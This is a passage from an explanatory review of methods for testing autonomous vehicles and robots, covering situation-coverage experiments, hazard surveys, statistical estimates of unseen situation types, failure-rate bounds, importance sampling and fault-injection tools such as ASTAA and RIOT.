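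The 60 separate values did help with diagnosis. Failures became more common as standing water increased, which the researchers attribute to noise in the camera images. Low friction made little difference, so the developers of this car should probably improve its detection in wet conditions before improving its brakes.

Random testing again exposed more failures overall when Proma and Alexander seeded narrower faults. They had suspected that the earlier faults were too easy to find and that guidance would do better with narrower ones. With the narrower braking fault, the guided tests produced 27 failures, fewer than with no fault. The researchers suggest that the car's simple software and single camera could explain this. A car that brakes later should not have fewer collisions, so chance differences between runs may have been at least as large as the effect of the fault.

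Narrowing the faults also brought the experiment closer to the background noise, but it did not move the faults into rare boxes. A confidence limit of 0.80 affects the car whenever the image is poor, and the generator produces poor images all the time. A harder test for random generation would be a fault that appears only in dense fog on one pair of routes, which would affect about 1 run in 72 with six levels of fog and 12 route pairs.

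### A robot arm beside a worker

In *SASSI*, Lesage and Alexander (2021) studied a factory robot arm that carries small metal parts between a workbench and a welder, while a human operator supplies the parts. In the real factory, walls separate the arm from the operator. Lesage and Alexander removed them in a detailed simulation of the work cell and relied on a sensor that stops the arm when someone enters.

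Their method starts from a safety analysis of the system, from which they took three hazards, such as a collision, and two unsafe control actions, such as moving the arm while the cell is obstructed. They compared random testing with five versions of guided search, which used a danger score to choose the positions of the arm and operator, and ran each method 1,000 times. They seeded no faults, so they compared the methods by how many dangerous situations each reached.

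All six methods triggered all five events. Their coverage of pairs of conditions ranged from 54.1% to 55.0%, with random testing at 54.8%. The cell without walls was so dangerous that only one of the six methods ever produced a run without any of the five events, so searching for dangerous situations could not save much effort over random testing.

Proma and Alexander also argue that the search's results cannot easily support a claim that testing was thorough, because the search followed a danger score instead of coverage. This matters for a safety case because a list of the hazards found does not show that no serious ones remain.

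The situation measures were still useful for examining the results. In one of the searches, Lesage and Alexander grouped the runs by the highest-ranked hazard and unsafe action in each, using the order in which the safety analysis numbers them. They then reviewed examples from each group and discovered that the arm could reach outside its cell and hit the operator. They also found collisions between the operator and a stationary arm. The safety analysis contained no unsafe action that would have warned of these collisions, so the tests had exposed a gap in the analysis rather than a fault in the code.

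### A drone in a mine

Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, applied situation coverage to a drone that surveys an underground mine. They built the simulated mine from laser scans of a laboratory mock-up. The drone flies from an open area into the mine, turns a corner, follows a wall and returns. It must avoid collisions and slow down when it detects a person within a set distance.

SCALOFT classifies situations by five features with two values each: whether the route turns a corner, whether there is an obstacle, whether a waypoint is near a wall, whether the mine is lit or completely dark, and whether a person is present. These give 32 combinations. SCALOFT generates situations at random and records which combinations have occurred, so coverage does not guide the tests. If all combinations were equally likely, it would need about 130 runs on average to cover all 32.

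The researchers chose which faults to seed using guidewords from HAZOP, a hazard analysis method in which engineers ask what would happen if something were late, excessive or unintended. For "late", they delayed the detection of people by three seconds, and the drone failed to slow down. For "unintended", they introduced a false collision signal every 20 seconds, and the drone hit a wall. For "more", they increased the threshold for reaching a waypoint, and the drone collided before it got to the next one.

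SCALOFT detected all three seeded faults, which were selected more systematically than those in the car experiments, but the researchers did not compare it with any other method. The drone also crashed without a seeded fault when they turned off the lights. It flew a short way using its depth camera, rounded a corner and hit a bar.

In *Targeting the Right Situations*, Proma (2026) used the same simulation in October 2026 to compare two methods of choosing test situations. One picked situations at random, and the other kept only those with an estimated risk above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison used mutation testing, in which the tester makes small changes to the code, called mutants, and counts how often the tests detect them.

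| Change to the drone's code | Detected in random runs | Detected in high-risk runs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operator | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Boundary condition | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Stored state | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Conditional logic | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Arithmetic and stored state together | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| All runs | 12 of 50 (24%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is uncertain. Proma reports no runs of the unchanged software in the same high-risk situations. Since the normal drone had already crashed in total darkness, some of the 48 detections could be crashes that would have happened without the mutant. If the unchanged drone failed in 90% of these situations, a test that counted every crash would "detect" a change with no effect, such as an edited code comment, 90% of the time. Ten control runs per method would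 have resolved much of this uncertainty.

The percentages also count repeated detections of the same mutant. Random testing exposed four of the five mutants at least once, and a developer needs only one failing run to start looking for a bug. By that measure, the gap is four mutants against five, which is much smaller than the gap between 24% and 96%.

The risk estimates came from expert rules, for instance that a dark, narrow tunnel is more dangerous than a wide, well-lit one. The program applied these rules with fuzzy logic, which lets a tunnel be partly narrow instead of forcing it into one category. *Fuzzifying the Operational Design Domain* (Proma, Bin Firoz, Paterson and three colleagues, 2026) found that gradual transitions moved many situations from high to medium risk, compared with categories that do not overlap. This makes the selection finer, but the cutoff still excludes every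 situation with a risk below 0.7. A tester who runs only high-risk situations may therefore miss a fault that occurs in wide tunnels, such as the drone losing its position because the walls are out of sensor range.

This experiment therefore supports testing in difficult conditions more than covering all conditions. When the number of runs is limited, doing more of one leaves less room for the other. For example, a tester who uses 90 of 100 runs in dark, narrow tunnels has ten left for the rest of the mine.

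### How much the null results show

The three car comparisons used only two simulated cars, because Proma and Alexander reused the CARLA framework. Rob Alexander, who helped propose situation coverage, co-authored all three comparisons, the robot arm study and SCALOFT. The disappointing results are more credible because the researchers are unlikely to have wanted them, but other groups still need to repeat the work on other robots.

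Both cars were also immature, and each failed in about 30% of runs before anyone seeded a fault. A manufacturer would normally fix such a car before spending much on elaborate testing, and most of the faults left by then would be rare. A fault that occurs in 1 run in 5,000 has about a 4% chance of appearing in 218 random runs. The experiments provide almost no information about such rare faults.

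The seeded faults may not resemble real ones either. Many degrade a sensor or a setting, and so affect the car nearly everywhere. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae motivated situation coverage with a different kind of fault, such as software that ignores the length of lorries. A realistic set would include faults where the code for a particular combination of circumstances is missing. These are harder to write and harder to detect among a car's other failures.

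A separate weakness is that the boxes are coarse. Two of the distances on the MASON maps describe only the neighbourhood of the target, and thousands of quite different maps can have the same three values. A guided program that fills such boxes may produce little more variety than a random one in the ways that affect the car. Finer boxes might work better, but they need more runs.

These results don't show that random testing is good enough, because two methods can perform equally well in an experiment and both miss a fault that later injures someone. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that random testing cannot provide sufficient evidence for autonomous vehicles, even after a very large number of simulated miles, because there are so many possible scenarios. It also argues that no simple coverage criterion exists to guide the choice of tests.

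Speed of generation also affects which method is worth using. The MASON program simulated about 170 maps and examined 20,000 in the time that random testing took to simulate 218, so examining a map took at most about 1/400 as long as simulating it with all seven faults. Discarding unwanted situations before the run would save much time in a slow, detailed simulator and even more with a real robot, since a tester can reject a planned route in seconds but may need an hour to drive it.

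### Coverage as a check on existing tests

Supporters of situation coverage can reply that these experiments used it for the wrong purpose, which was to generate situations. A tester could generate them by any method, including random selection, and then use coverage to find what the set lacks. *WM-Cov* (2026), which concerns driving simulators that generate their scenes with a learned model, applies coverage after a program has generated the tests and before anyone counts them as evidence.

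In an earlier research plan, *Situation Coverage Based Safety Analysis of an Autonomous Aerial Drone*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2024) also proposed to evaluate the coverage of existing test suites separately from generating new situations. SCALOFT partly does this by measuring the coverage of random tests, but it does not compare test sets with different coverage to see which finds more faults.

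To test whether coverage works as a check, researchers would need to compare many test sets of the same size, made in different ways, and see whether those with higher coverage find more distinct faults. The faults would have to be ones that only some of the sets expose. The sets must be the same size because a larger set will usually have higher coverage and find more faults. None of the studies in this section made this comparison. The analysis behind the weak correlation on the MASON maps comes closest, but all of its test sets came from the guided program, they differed in size, and the researchers measured the percentage of failing runs instead of counting distinct faults.

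An experiment at the University of Bristol gives some reason for caution about situation coverage. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) used simulated pedestrians to test a car on a straight road. Some pedestrians moved at random, while others reacted to the car or planned their movements. Each set-up had one to five pedestrians and was run in five batches of 100 tests. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. With few pedestrians, the more purposeful ones produced more interesting tests but lower situation coverage.

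The random pedestrians achieved higher coverage than the purposeful ones, partly because the simulation ended each test as soon as something interesting happened, which left the purposeful pedestrians less time to create further situations. The study did not record whether the car passed each test, so its results don't show which pedestrians would have found more faults.

A coverage check can be useful even if it does not predict the number of faults, as long as someone reads the list of empty boxes as well as the percentage. The random tests on the MASON maps left about 138 of the 216 boxes empty. A reviewer who saw that many of them required a long trip could have asked for longer trips, which would probably have exposed the overtaking faults more often.

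## How can testers estimate what their list of situations misses?

Coverage is the percentage of listed situations that have been tested, so it doesn't measure how many situations the list misses. If the delivery company lists 60 situations and tests its robot in all of them, coverage is 100%, whether the robot could meet 61 kinds of situation on the pavement or 6,000. Improving the list can lower coverage. If somebody walks the routes and adds 20 situations, coverage drops to 75% until the testers run those too.

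Measuring coverage against written requirements or a defined operational domain doesn't remove this problem, because the check can include only what somebody has already named. BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), the British edition of ISO 34505, includes criteria for judging how well test cases cover the requirements and the operational domain. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all relevant aspects of the operational design domain.

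The missing situations include the unknown hazards described in ISO 21448. Testers can look for them before release by studying the robot's surroundings, and after release by studying what the robot encounters. Some statistical methods also let testers estimate how much they still haven't found.

### A survey of the surroundings

A team at Bristol Robotics Laboratory began a conventional hazard analysis of a robot waiter, using a set of guidewords to ask how each of its tasks, such as picking up a drink, could fail. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) report in *Environmental Hazard Analysis* that this worked well for errors inside the robot but did not prompt the team to consider what the robot might meet. The team could hardly rate the severity of a collision without knowing whether the robot would hit a chair or a child.

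The researchers therefore distinguish mission tasks, such as fetching the drink, from non-mission tasks, which the robot must perform to stay operational and avoid causing harm. Stopping for a toddler who sits down in its path is a non-mission task. The researchers suspect that the great majority of an autonomous robot's tasks are non-mission tasks, although a list derived from its mission contains few of them.

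Their method, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, starts from the surroundings. Analysts work through a checklist of categories and write down everything the robot could plausibly meet in each:

| Group | Categories | Possible entries for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, anything else | Station forecourt, wet leaves, kerb, low sun |
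| Obstacles and simple objects | Points, lines, surfaces and volumes; volumes may be immovable, movable or moving | Bollard light, dog lead, glass door, mound of shovelled snow, rolling ball |
| Agents, which move with a purpose | Automatic machines, other robots, animals, humans | Car park barrier, another delivery robot, dog, child |

For each entry, the analysts then record how the robot interacts with it, how the interaction could fail, what harm could follow and which safety measures would help. In a worksheet for a robot that guides elderly people around a care home, one entry is a staircase. The robot might mistake it for a wall or fall down it, and the proposed measures include a gate and a sensor pointed at the floor.

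Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that the shape categories are complete, because every object looks to the robot like a point, a line, a surface or a volume. That is true, but they leave analysts to supply the examples in each category, and analysts can miss some, such as a mound of shovelled snow under volumes.

The researchers tried the method on three robots. At a workshop in 2011, four people spent less than two hours on the robot waiter. They identified many safety requirements and could clearly have found more, but they left one column of the worksheet empty and needed the researchers' help to finish. Another workshop group analysed a search-and-rescue robot and listed situations such as burning rooms and vertical drops. Participants said the method made them consider issues they might otherwise have missed. However, nobody involved knew enough about rescue work to judge with confidence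 whether they had identified the hazards.

In the third and most extensive trial, a master's student analysed the care-home guide. The student brainstormed a list of situations without surveying a care home. The list includes full-height mirrors, guide dogs, beads spilt on the floor, children playing with the robot and cables for portable appliances. It omits, for example, oxygen tubing, which a care worker might well have added.

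These trials show that people can use the method, but not how much it finds that other methods miss. None was a complete analysis, and the researchers did not compare the lists with those of a second team or with later incidents. With a second team's list, testers could also roughly estimate how many situations are missing. Suppose one team lists 50 situations and another lists 40, with 32 in common. The first team found 32 of the second team's 40, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all situations, there are about 50 / 0.8 ≈ 62 in total, of which the two teams together listed 58. This estimate of the total is probably too low, since both teams are likely to overlook the same obscure situations.

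The survey also becomes harder as robots become more versatile. Dogramadzi and colleagues expect the number of interactions to grow rapidly with the number of tasks and places, until listing them by hand takes too much work to be practical.

### Surprises in service

Once robots are on the street, they meet things that no analyst imagined. Philip Koopman's blog post *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) proposes tracking how often these surprises occur. A surprise is a gap in the requirements or something in the environment that the developers did not know about. An ordinary software bug is different because the developers knew what the system should do but built it wrongly.

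For a self-driving car, one source of data is the log of times a safety driver took over. Engineers have to review each takeover, because most may have causes other than a situation missing from the list. The delivery company could review its robots' calls to the operator in the same way. If 380 of a week's 400 calls are about familiar obstacles, 15 are caused by software bugs and 5 are about things missing from the list, only those 5 are surprises.

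The idea of tracking how often surprises occur comes from software reliability growth modelling, in which engineers use the falling number of bugs found each week to project how many remain. Koopman applies it to deciding whether to release a vehicle. If surprises occur every hour in testing, they will probably keep occurring about that often after release. Hourly surprises are unlikely after many thousands of hours of testing without one. A rising rate of surprises can mean that the software has become worse at handling novelty or that the world has changed.

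This only works if somebody looks for surprises. A robot that mistakes a dog lead for a crack in the pavement won't call the operator, and if it happens not to run into the lead, nobody will record a surprise. Koopman therefore wants companies to also investigate near misses and odd but harmless behaviour.

### Types seen exactly once

Good-Turing estimation uses a log of encounters to estimate the chance that the next encounter will be of a type not yet in the log. Suppose the delivery company has logged 10,000 encounters and sorted them into types, and 12 of the types occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 12 / 10,000, or 0.12%.

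This is because 12 of the 10,000 encounters in the log are the only ones of their type, so each would have been new if it had come last. If the encounters could equally well have come in any order, the last one had a 0.12% chance of being new, and the next one has almost the same chance.

Let pᵢ be the probability that an encounter belongs to type i, and n the number of encounters. The expected share of encounters whose type occurs only once is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types. The average chance that the next encounter is of a new type is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all types. Corresponding terms differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ, which is close to 1 for rare types.

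At a chance of 0.12%, a fleet with 200,000 encounters a day would meet types missing from the original list about 240 times a day. The estimate is rough, since another 10,000 encounters on the same streets could easily produce 8 such types or 16. It does not show how many types are missing, which might be 12 with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each or 1,200 with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 each. It also does not measure danger, because a new type of encounter can be harmless.

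The most serious weakness is that the result depends on how the company divides encounters into types. The same log could produce any of these hypothetical estimates:

| What the log records | Types seen once | Estimated chance of a new type |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle or no obstacle | 0 | 0% |
| Kind of object | 12 | 0.12% |
| Kind of object and surface under the robot | 150 | 1.5% |
| Kind of object, surface and distance to the nearest centimetre | 9,000 | 90% |

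All of these figures are correct, but most are useless. Testers should group encounters into one type only if the robot handles them alike, which is the uniformity hypothesis again. A company can get a reassuring figure by using broad types, so it should publish its types with the estimate.

### The coupon collector

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) uses a different calculation to decide when to stop collecting driving data. It is based on the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many stickers a collector has to buy to complete a football sticker album. Each scenario type, such as a lane change or a cut-in, is a picture in the album. The previous section used the simplest version of the problem, for 60 equally likely junction boxes. Here, some scenario types are more likely than others, and testers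 don't know how many types exist.

Their method works as follows:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate how often each type occurs.
2. Add one hypothetical type that nobody has seen, with a chosen probability p, and scale the others down so that the total is still 1.
3. Simulate random draws many times to find the number of samples S after which every type, including the hypothetical one, has turned up with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
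4. If the real data contain more than S samples and no new type has appeared, stop collecting.

They tried this on four distributions. Three were invented, and the city distribution with six types was based on data collected by the US Department of Transportation. The last two columns give the number of samples needed for 95%:

| Distribution | Known types | Rarest known type | S for p = 0.001 | S for p = 0.0001 |
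|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, early | 15 | 0.025 | 2,991 | 29,966 |
| Motorway, later | 45 | 0.003 | 3,001 | 30,312 |
| City, early | 6 | 0.0019 | 3,063 | 29,988 |
| City, later | 30 | 0.0001 | 46,007 | 47,876 |

In the first three rows, the number of known types hardly matters because the hypothetical type is rarer than all the others. By the time it appears, the others almost always have too. A tester could then skip the simulation and calculate the number of samples directly. The chance of missing a type with probability p in S samples is (1 − p)^S, which falls to 5% when S is about 3/p, or 3,000 and 30,000 samples here.

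The last row is higher because the simulation also continues until fifteen known types, with probabilities of 0.0001 to 0.0005, have appeared. The tester doesn't need to find these again. In this row too, about 3,000 samples are enough to rule out a missing type with a probability of 0.001.

Hauer and colleagues apply the criterion to the later motorway data, which contain 50,000 samples. For p = 0.0001 and a probability of 99%, S is 46,561, so they conclude that, with 99% probability, no type this common remains undiscovered. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the calculation shows only that if such a type existed, the data would have contained it with a probability of at least 99%. How likely the type is to exist also depends on how plausible it was beforehand.

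The model also adds only one unseen type. If the roads really had 100 rare types, each with a probability of 0.0001, then after 50,000 samples each would have a 0.7% chance of still being missing, but the chance that at least one was missing would be about 49%. Good-Turing estimation avoids this problem because it estimates the total probability of all the missing types.

Any single type with a probability above about 0.03% had at least a 95% chance of appearing in the delivery company's 10,000 encounters. The missing types together have an estimated probability of 0.12%. Taken together, these results mean that the company probably missed several types, none of them very common.

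Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that a tester has no obvious way to choose p in advance, and that the number of types automatic sorting produces can depend on how it measures similarity. They also leave open whether testers have tried each known type often enough to find a fault like the lorry one.

### A very large number of rare types

When a test drive turns up a surprise, developers usually fix the problem and continue driving. Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that this might never make a vehicle safe enough, because the surprises may have a heavy-tailed distribution. In such a distribution, each rare type of surprise is unlikely to occur, but there are so many types that their combined risk remains considerable.

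A comparison of two towns shows how this works. In both, situations missing from the list cause the delivery robot to fail on 1 trip in 1,000. The first town has 10 such types, each causing a failure on 1 trip in 10,000. The second has 10,000 types, each causing one on 1 trip in 10 million. Engineers fix every type perfectly after its first failure. The failure rate then falls as follows:

| Trips driven | Failure rate left with 10 types | Failure rate left with 10,000 types |
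|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% of the original | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0% | 90% |

After 100,000 trips, the engineers in the second town have fixed about 100 types, ten times as many as in the first town, but the robot is hardly any safer. The towns' failure rates were indistinguishable on the first day. The rate of surprises would later distinguish them, because it falls sharply in the first town and barely changes in the second.

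Rare types of situation can involve only common objects. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any decent set of training data contains. If the person is resting a hand on a fixed pole, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay until the worker turns the sign round. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, argues that rare problems are numerous because situations vary in many dimensions, and the number of corners of a space grows exponentially with its dimensions.

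The post also considers the objection that a tail must end somewhere, and answers that the end may be too far away to help. A town has a finite number of relevantly different situations, just as an insurance company cannot pay out more than the value of everything it insures. The second town's tail ends after 10,000 types of situation, but its engineers would still need tens of millions of trips to get near the end.

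A better objection is that one fix can deal with many types. If every fix in the second town also dealt with 99 related types, the 10,000 types would behave like 100 groups, and 37% of the original failure rate would remain after 100,000 trips. Koopman agreed in 2018 that it would help to generalise from observed cases to whole classes. He is now less sure that fixes always work even for the observed case, and cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

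Koopman's assumption that real surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution needs to be tested against data. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that a power law, a typical heavy-tailed distribution, describes the randomness in how both people and automated vehicles drive, especially in rare cases. This makes the assumption more plausible, but the finding is about variation in driving behaviour, not the number of types of situation.

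Koopman doubts that developers will solve the problem by training in the foreseeable future. He wants vehicles to recognise when they face something new and to get help from a remote assistant. A robot can meet requirement R in an unlisted situation if it notices that the situation is new and can stop safely, so a gap in the list need not cause an accident.

### Counting failures without a list

A tester can also ignore types and count failures. If a robot fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n clean runs, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, the limit is about 0.1%.

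The formula is the same as the one for a missing scenario type, with "failure" in place of "new type". With this version, testers don't have to decide whether wet leaves and wet moss are different situations. The runs include unlisted situations automatically, in proportion to how often they occur.

However, the limit is weak for rare accidents. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a fleet that makes 5,000 deliveries a day could have five failures a day. A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the limit from 0.10% to 0.16%. To support a rate of one in a million, the company would need 3 million clean runs. For fatal accidents on German motorways, Hauer and colleagues cite an earlier calculation that 6.61 billion kilometres of driving would be needed.

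The runs must also be representative, with situations occurring as often as they do in service. This gives random testing an advantage over guided testing that the seeded-fault comparisons did not measure. A tester who selects high-risk tunnels for a drone may find more faults, but can't use 3/n to estimate the failure rate of ordinary flights. Random runs are representative only if the generator uses realistic frequencies, rather than, for example, producing each of six fog levels equally often.

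### Repeated days, new seasons and software updates

Good-Turing estimation, the coupon model and the 3/n limit all assume independent samples, but samples from robot tests are rarely independent. Suppose the 3,000 clean runs took place over 30 days, 100 a day, and each day's weather determines whether that day's runs all succeed or all fail. The tester then has only 30 independent samples, and the 3/n limit rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

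Dependence between encounters can also distort the Good-Turing estimate. If the robot meets twelve stilt walkers at one street festival, the log lists that type twelve times, although all twelve sightings come from a single occasion. Clusters like this reduce the number of types seen only once, which makes the list look more complete than it is. The company can partly correct for this by counting the types that appeared on only one day instead of the types seen only once.

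The samples must also come from the place and season in which the robot will work. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that are common in the mountains. Summer encounters are a poor guide to how many new types will appear in winter. Even a year of data can go out of date when a city builds new bike lanes or another company deploys its own robots.

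In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) pointed out that every software update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate earlier driving experience. If the delivery company makes 5,000 runs a week and restarts its count after each weekly update, it can never claim a failure rate below 0.06%. To keep counting earlier runs, it has to argue that the update did not make the robot worse in any of the situations those runs included.

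A list of situations remains useful after an update better, because the weather and the pedestrians stay the same. But new software can change which situations the robot gets into. Hauer and colleagues describe a car that changes lanes into a gap between two others and comes too close to one of them. A later version keeps a larger safety distance, so it doesn't attempt the lane change. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that testers need to derive new test cases for each new system, since a recorded drive that tests one car well may be irrelevant for another. The delivery company can therefore keep its list of types after an update, but it should recalculate how often each occurs and run the tests again.

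## Which test techniques suit each side of the boundary?

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a pavement covered in slush. The company's domain statement permits dry and wet surfaces and up to 5 cm of fresh snow but does not mention slush, so somebody has to decide whether slush is a normal condition. The decision affects how often slush appears in the tests, which requirement the robot must meet, and what the engineers do after a failure.

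### One hundred runs in slush

Suppose the testers run the robot 100 times in slush. It delivers the parcel in 70 runs, stops safely and calls its operator in 27, and slides into a dummy pedestrian in 3. If slush is inside the domain, requirement S applies and the robot has failed 30 times. If slush is outside the domain, only R applies and it has failed three times. The three collisions are failures either way, so the engineers can start work on them before anyone decides whether slush is inside the domain.

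| | Slush is a normal condition | Slush is outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | As often as on real trips, say 2% of runs | As often as the tester likes, up to every run |
| Test oracle | S: parcel at the right door within thirty minutes, nobody touched | R: safe stop, nobody touched, operator called |
| Pass threshold | A failure rate over all trips, such as one failed delivery in 100 | No violation of R in a set number of slush runs, such as 300 |
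| Safe stop without a delivery | Failure | Pass |
| Usual remedy | Repair the robot or narrow the domain | Add a monitor that detects slush and stops the robot in time |

A single limit for all trips can hide a problem in slush. If 2% of trips are slushy, 1,000 trips sampled from normal use include about 20 in slush. A robot that fails to deliver on 30% of those fails on about six trips, or 0.6% of the total, and could still meet a limit of 1%. To detect the problem, the company would need a separate limit for slushy trips. In the right-hand column, 300 runs without an unsafe outcome support a limit of about 1% on unsafe outcomes per slushy trip, by the 3/n rule, but they don't measure how many parcels arrive.

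If the company narrows the domain, the 27 safe stops count as passes instead of defects. But as with the wet leaves, narrowing the domain doesn't keep the robot out of slush, so the company usually has to add the monitor too.

### Tests for normal conditions

The most direct technique is to design, for each written requirement, a test that could show the robot violating it. Chur and colleagues sort such tests by how much of the robot they include. For the restaurant robot's deliveries, a unit test would send simulated sensor data to a single component, such as the speed controller. An integration test would combine navigation with obstacle avoidance. An end-to-end test would have the whole robot drive from the kitchen to a table, and an acceptance test would add people moving around, as in a realistic restaurant. Smaller tests find faults early, when they are cheaper to fix, but a speed controller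 that passes its unit test may still receive a wrong position from another component.

Testers can also derive tests from a model of the robot's behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot has four modes (waiting, driving, at the door, stopped for help) and accepts five commands. The model defines a response to nine of the 20 combinations of mode and command, such as "start" while waiting. To test one of these nine, the tester puts the robot into the right mode, sends the command and compares the response with the model. The other 11 combinations, such as "unlock the lid" while driving, are invalid inputs.

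If the engineers then add "reject the command and stay in the same mode" to the model for each of the 11, all 20 combinations become conformity tests. In *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues make the general point that testers can treat robustness testing as conformance testing when a model covers the reaction to invalid inputs as well as valid ones. They describe a method for communication protocols that extends a specification in this way, but they knew of such methods being used only on a few toy examples. This approach works when somebody can list the invalid inputs, but nobody can specify a response to everything that might happen on a pavement.

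A third technique is to sample test conditions from expected use, so that the share of failures in the tests estimates the share in service. The difficulty is that most ordinary trips demand little of the robot. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, illustrate this with a car that joins a main road while another car approaches on it. Let the cars be x₁ and x₂ from the merge point, at speeds v₁ and v₂, and let the dangerous zone extend a distance d on either side of the point. If both keep their speed, they can collide only when

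|x₁/v₁ − x₂/v₂| ≤ d/v₁ + d/v₂.

At equal speeds and with d = 5 metres, the two vehicles' distances from the merge point must differ by no more than 10 metres for a conflict to occur. If they differ by more, a car that ignores the traffic will still pass the test. Li and colleagues call this false acceptance, and they want each test arranged so that the car fails unless it changes speed. For the same reason, they consider the number of conflicts a car has faced more informative than the distance it has driven.

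Testers can run more of the demanding trips and still estimate the failure rate in service if they correct for it afterwards. This is called importance sampling. Suppose slush occurs on 1% of trips, but the testers use it in 500 of 1,000 runs. The robot fails 20 times in slush and once elsewhere. Each slush run counts for 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of an ordinary run, and each other run for 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The estimated failure rate is

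(20 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 1,000 ≈ 0.24%,

whereas the uncorrected share is 2.1%. Most of the estimate now rests on one failure in ordinary conditions, so it is rough. The correction also requires the company to know how common slush really is.

### Bad values in live messages

To test how a robot handles invalid inputs, a tester inserts them deliberately. A robot's software consists of many programs that send each other messages, for example about its speed and position. ASTAA, a tool built by Hutchison and colleagues, intercepts these messages and changes selected values while the robot is running. It follows rules that each specify a type of message, a field in it, a start and end time, and the value to insert. For example, a rule might replace only the measured speed with NaN for two seconds.

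The robot has to be running because its software depends on continuous feedback. If a tester sent the wheel controller only one bad message, the controller might still be waiting to start. Of the 133 bugs that the researchers could classify in this respect, 74 appeared only with other messages before the bad value, after it, or both. One vehicle broke its speed limit only in reverse, because the software compared a negative speed with the limit.

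NaN caused a worse failure. Any test of whether NaN is greater than another number returns "false" under the rules of computer arithmetic. One robot checked whether its speed was greater than the limit, received "false" every time, and sped up indefinitely.

The researchers analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 projects:

| Finding | Share or number of bugs |
|---|---|
| One bad value in one field was enough | 42% |
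| One bad message with several changed fields was enough | 22% |
| The bad data had to occur more than once | 8% |
| The software crashed or hung | about 69% |
| A check on single values would have prevented the bug | 58 bugs |
| A check that values agree with each other would have prevented it | 40 bugs |
| Neither kind of check would have prevented it | 14 bugs |

As the first row shows, testers can find many bugs without trying long sequences of errors. But some of these bugs also needed 10 to 14 other fields to satisfy certain conditions. Real messages often meet those conditions already, while a program that generates messages from scratch would be unlikely to meet them all.

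Other failures are probably more important than the 69% figure suggests. Many of the systems had no safety specification, so the testers could detect little except crashes and hangs. In one system that had a specification, 64% of the bugs violated it without causing a crash or hang. With a better oracle, the same inputs might have revealed more unsafe behaviour in the other systems.

Most of the systems were prototypes, and the researchers did not compare their tool with another method on the same software. They do show that the usual fix on this side of the boundary can be simple, since a few lines of code can reject NaN or a negative array size. NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, which describes the tool and comes from the Carnegie Mellon centre that developed it, adds that testing this way is practical because field conditions are hard to repeat, so engineers can't easily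 use them to compare two versions of the software.

### From a component crash to an external cause

A component can crash on an input that no other part of the robot would ever send it. Developers with a long list of such crashes need to know which ones something outside the robot could cause. Some of the same researchers developed a method for this, which Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, in *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, call RIOT. It has four steps:

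1. Feed bad values to one component until it fails. This is much faster than running the whole robot.
2. Work out a general rule for the failure. The program removes messages that are not needed, identifies the fields that matter, and varies them to find which values cause the failure.
3. Change the robot's external inputs and use statistics to see which of them affect those fields.
4. Search for values of these external inputs that produce the failure.

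The researchers demonstrated the method on Husky, a wheeled robot whose path planner crashed on certain updates to its map. The program reduced a recording of a few thousand messages to a single message, and found that the planner crashed when the product of two numbers in that message, x and y, was negative or very large. It then found that the robot's speed and destination both affected these numbers, and identified destinations near the lower edge of the map that made the planner crash.

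These destinations were largely valid. An operator could have chosen one in normal use, and the robot should have driven there, so the crash was a conformity failure by the definitions used here. The researchers were led to it by invalid-input testing inside the system. They estimate that random testing of destinations would have needed about 60,000 runs for a 90% chance of finding the region, since only about one run in 26,000 would hit it. A dictionary of exceptional values would not have helped, because the destinations looked ordinary.

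However, the researchers had modified the robot's code for the demonstration. The original software ignores this kind of map update, so nobody could have crashed it this way from outside. The example shows that the method can work on a real code base, but not that the Husky had a dangerous defect.

### Valid commands at the wrong moment

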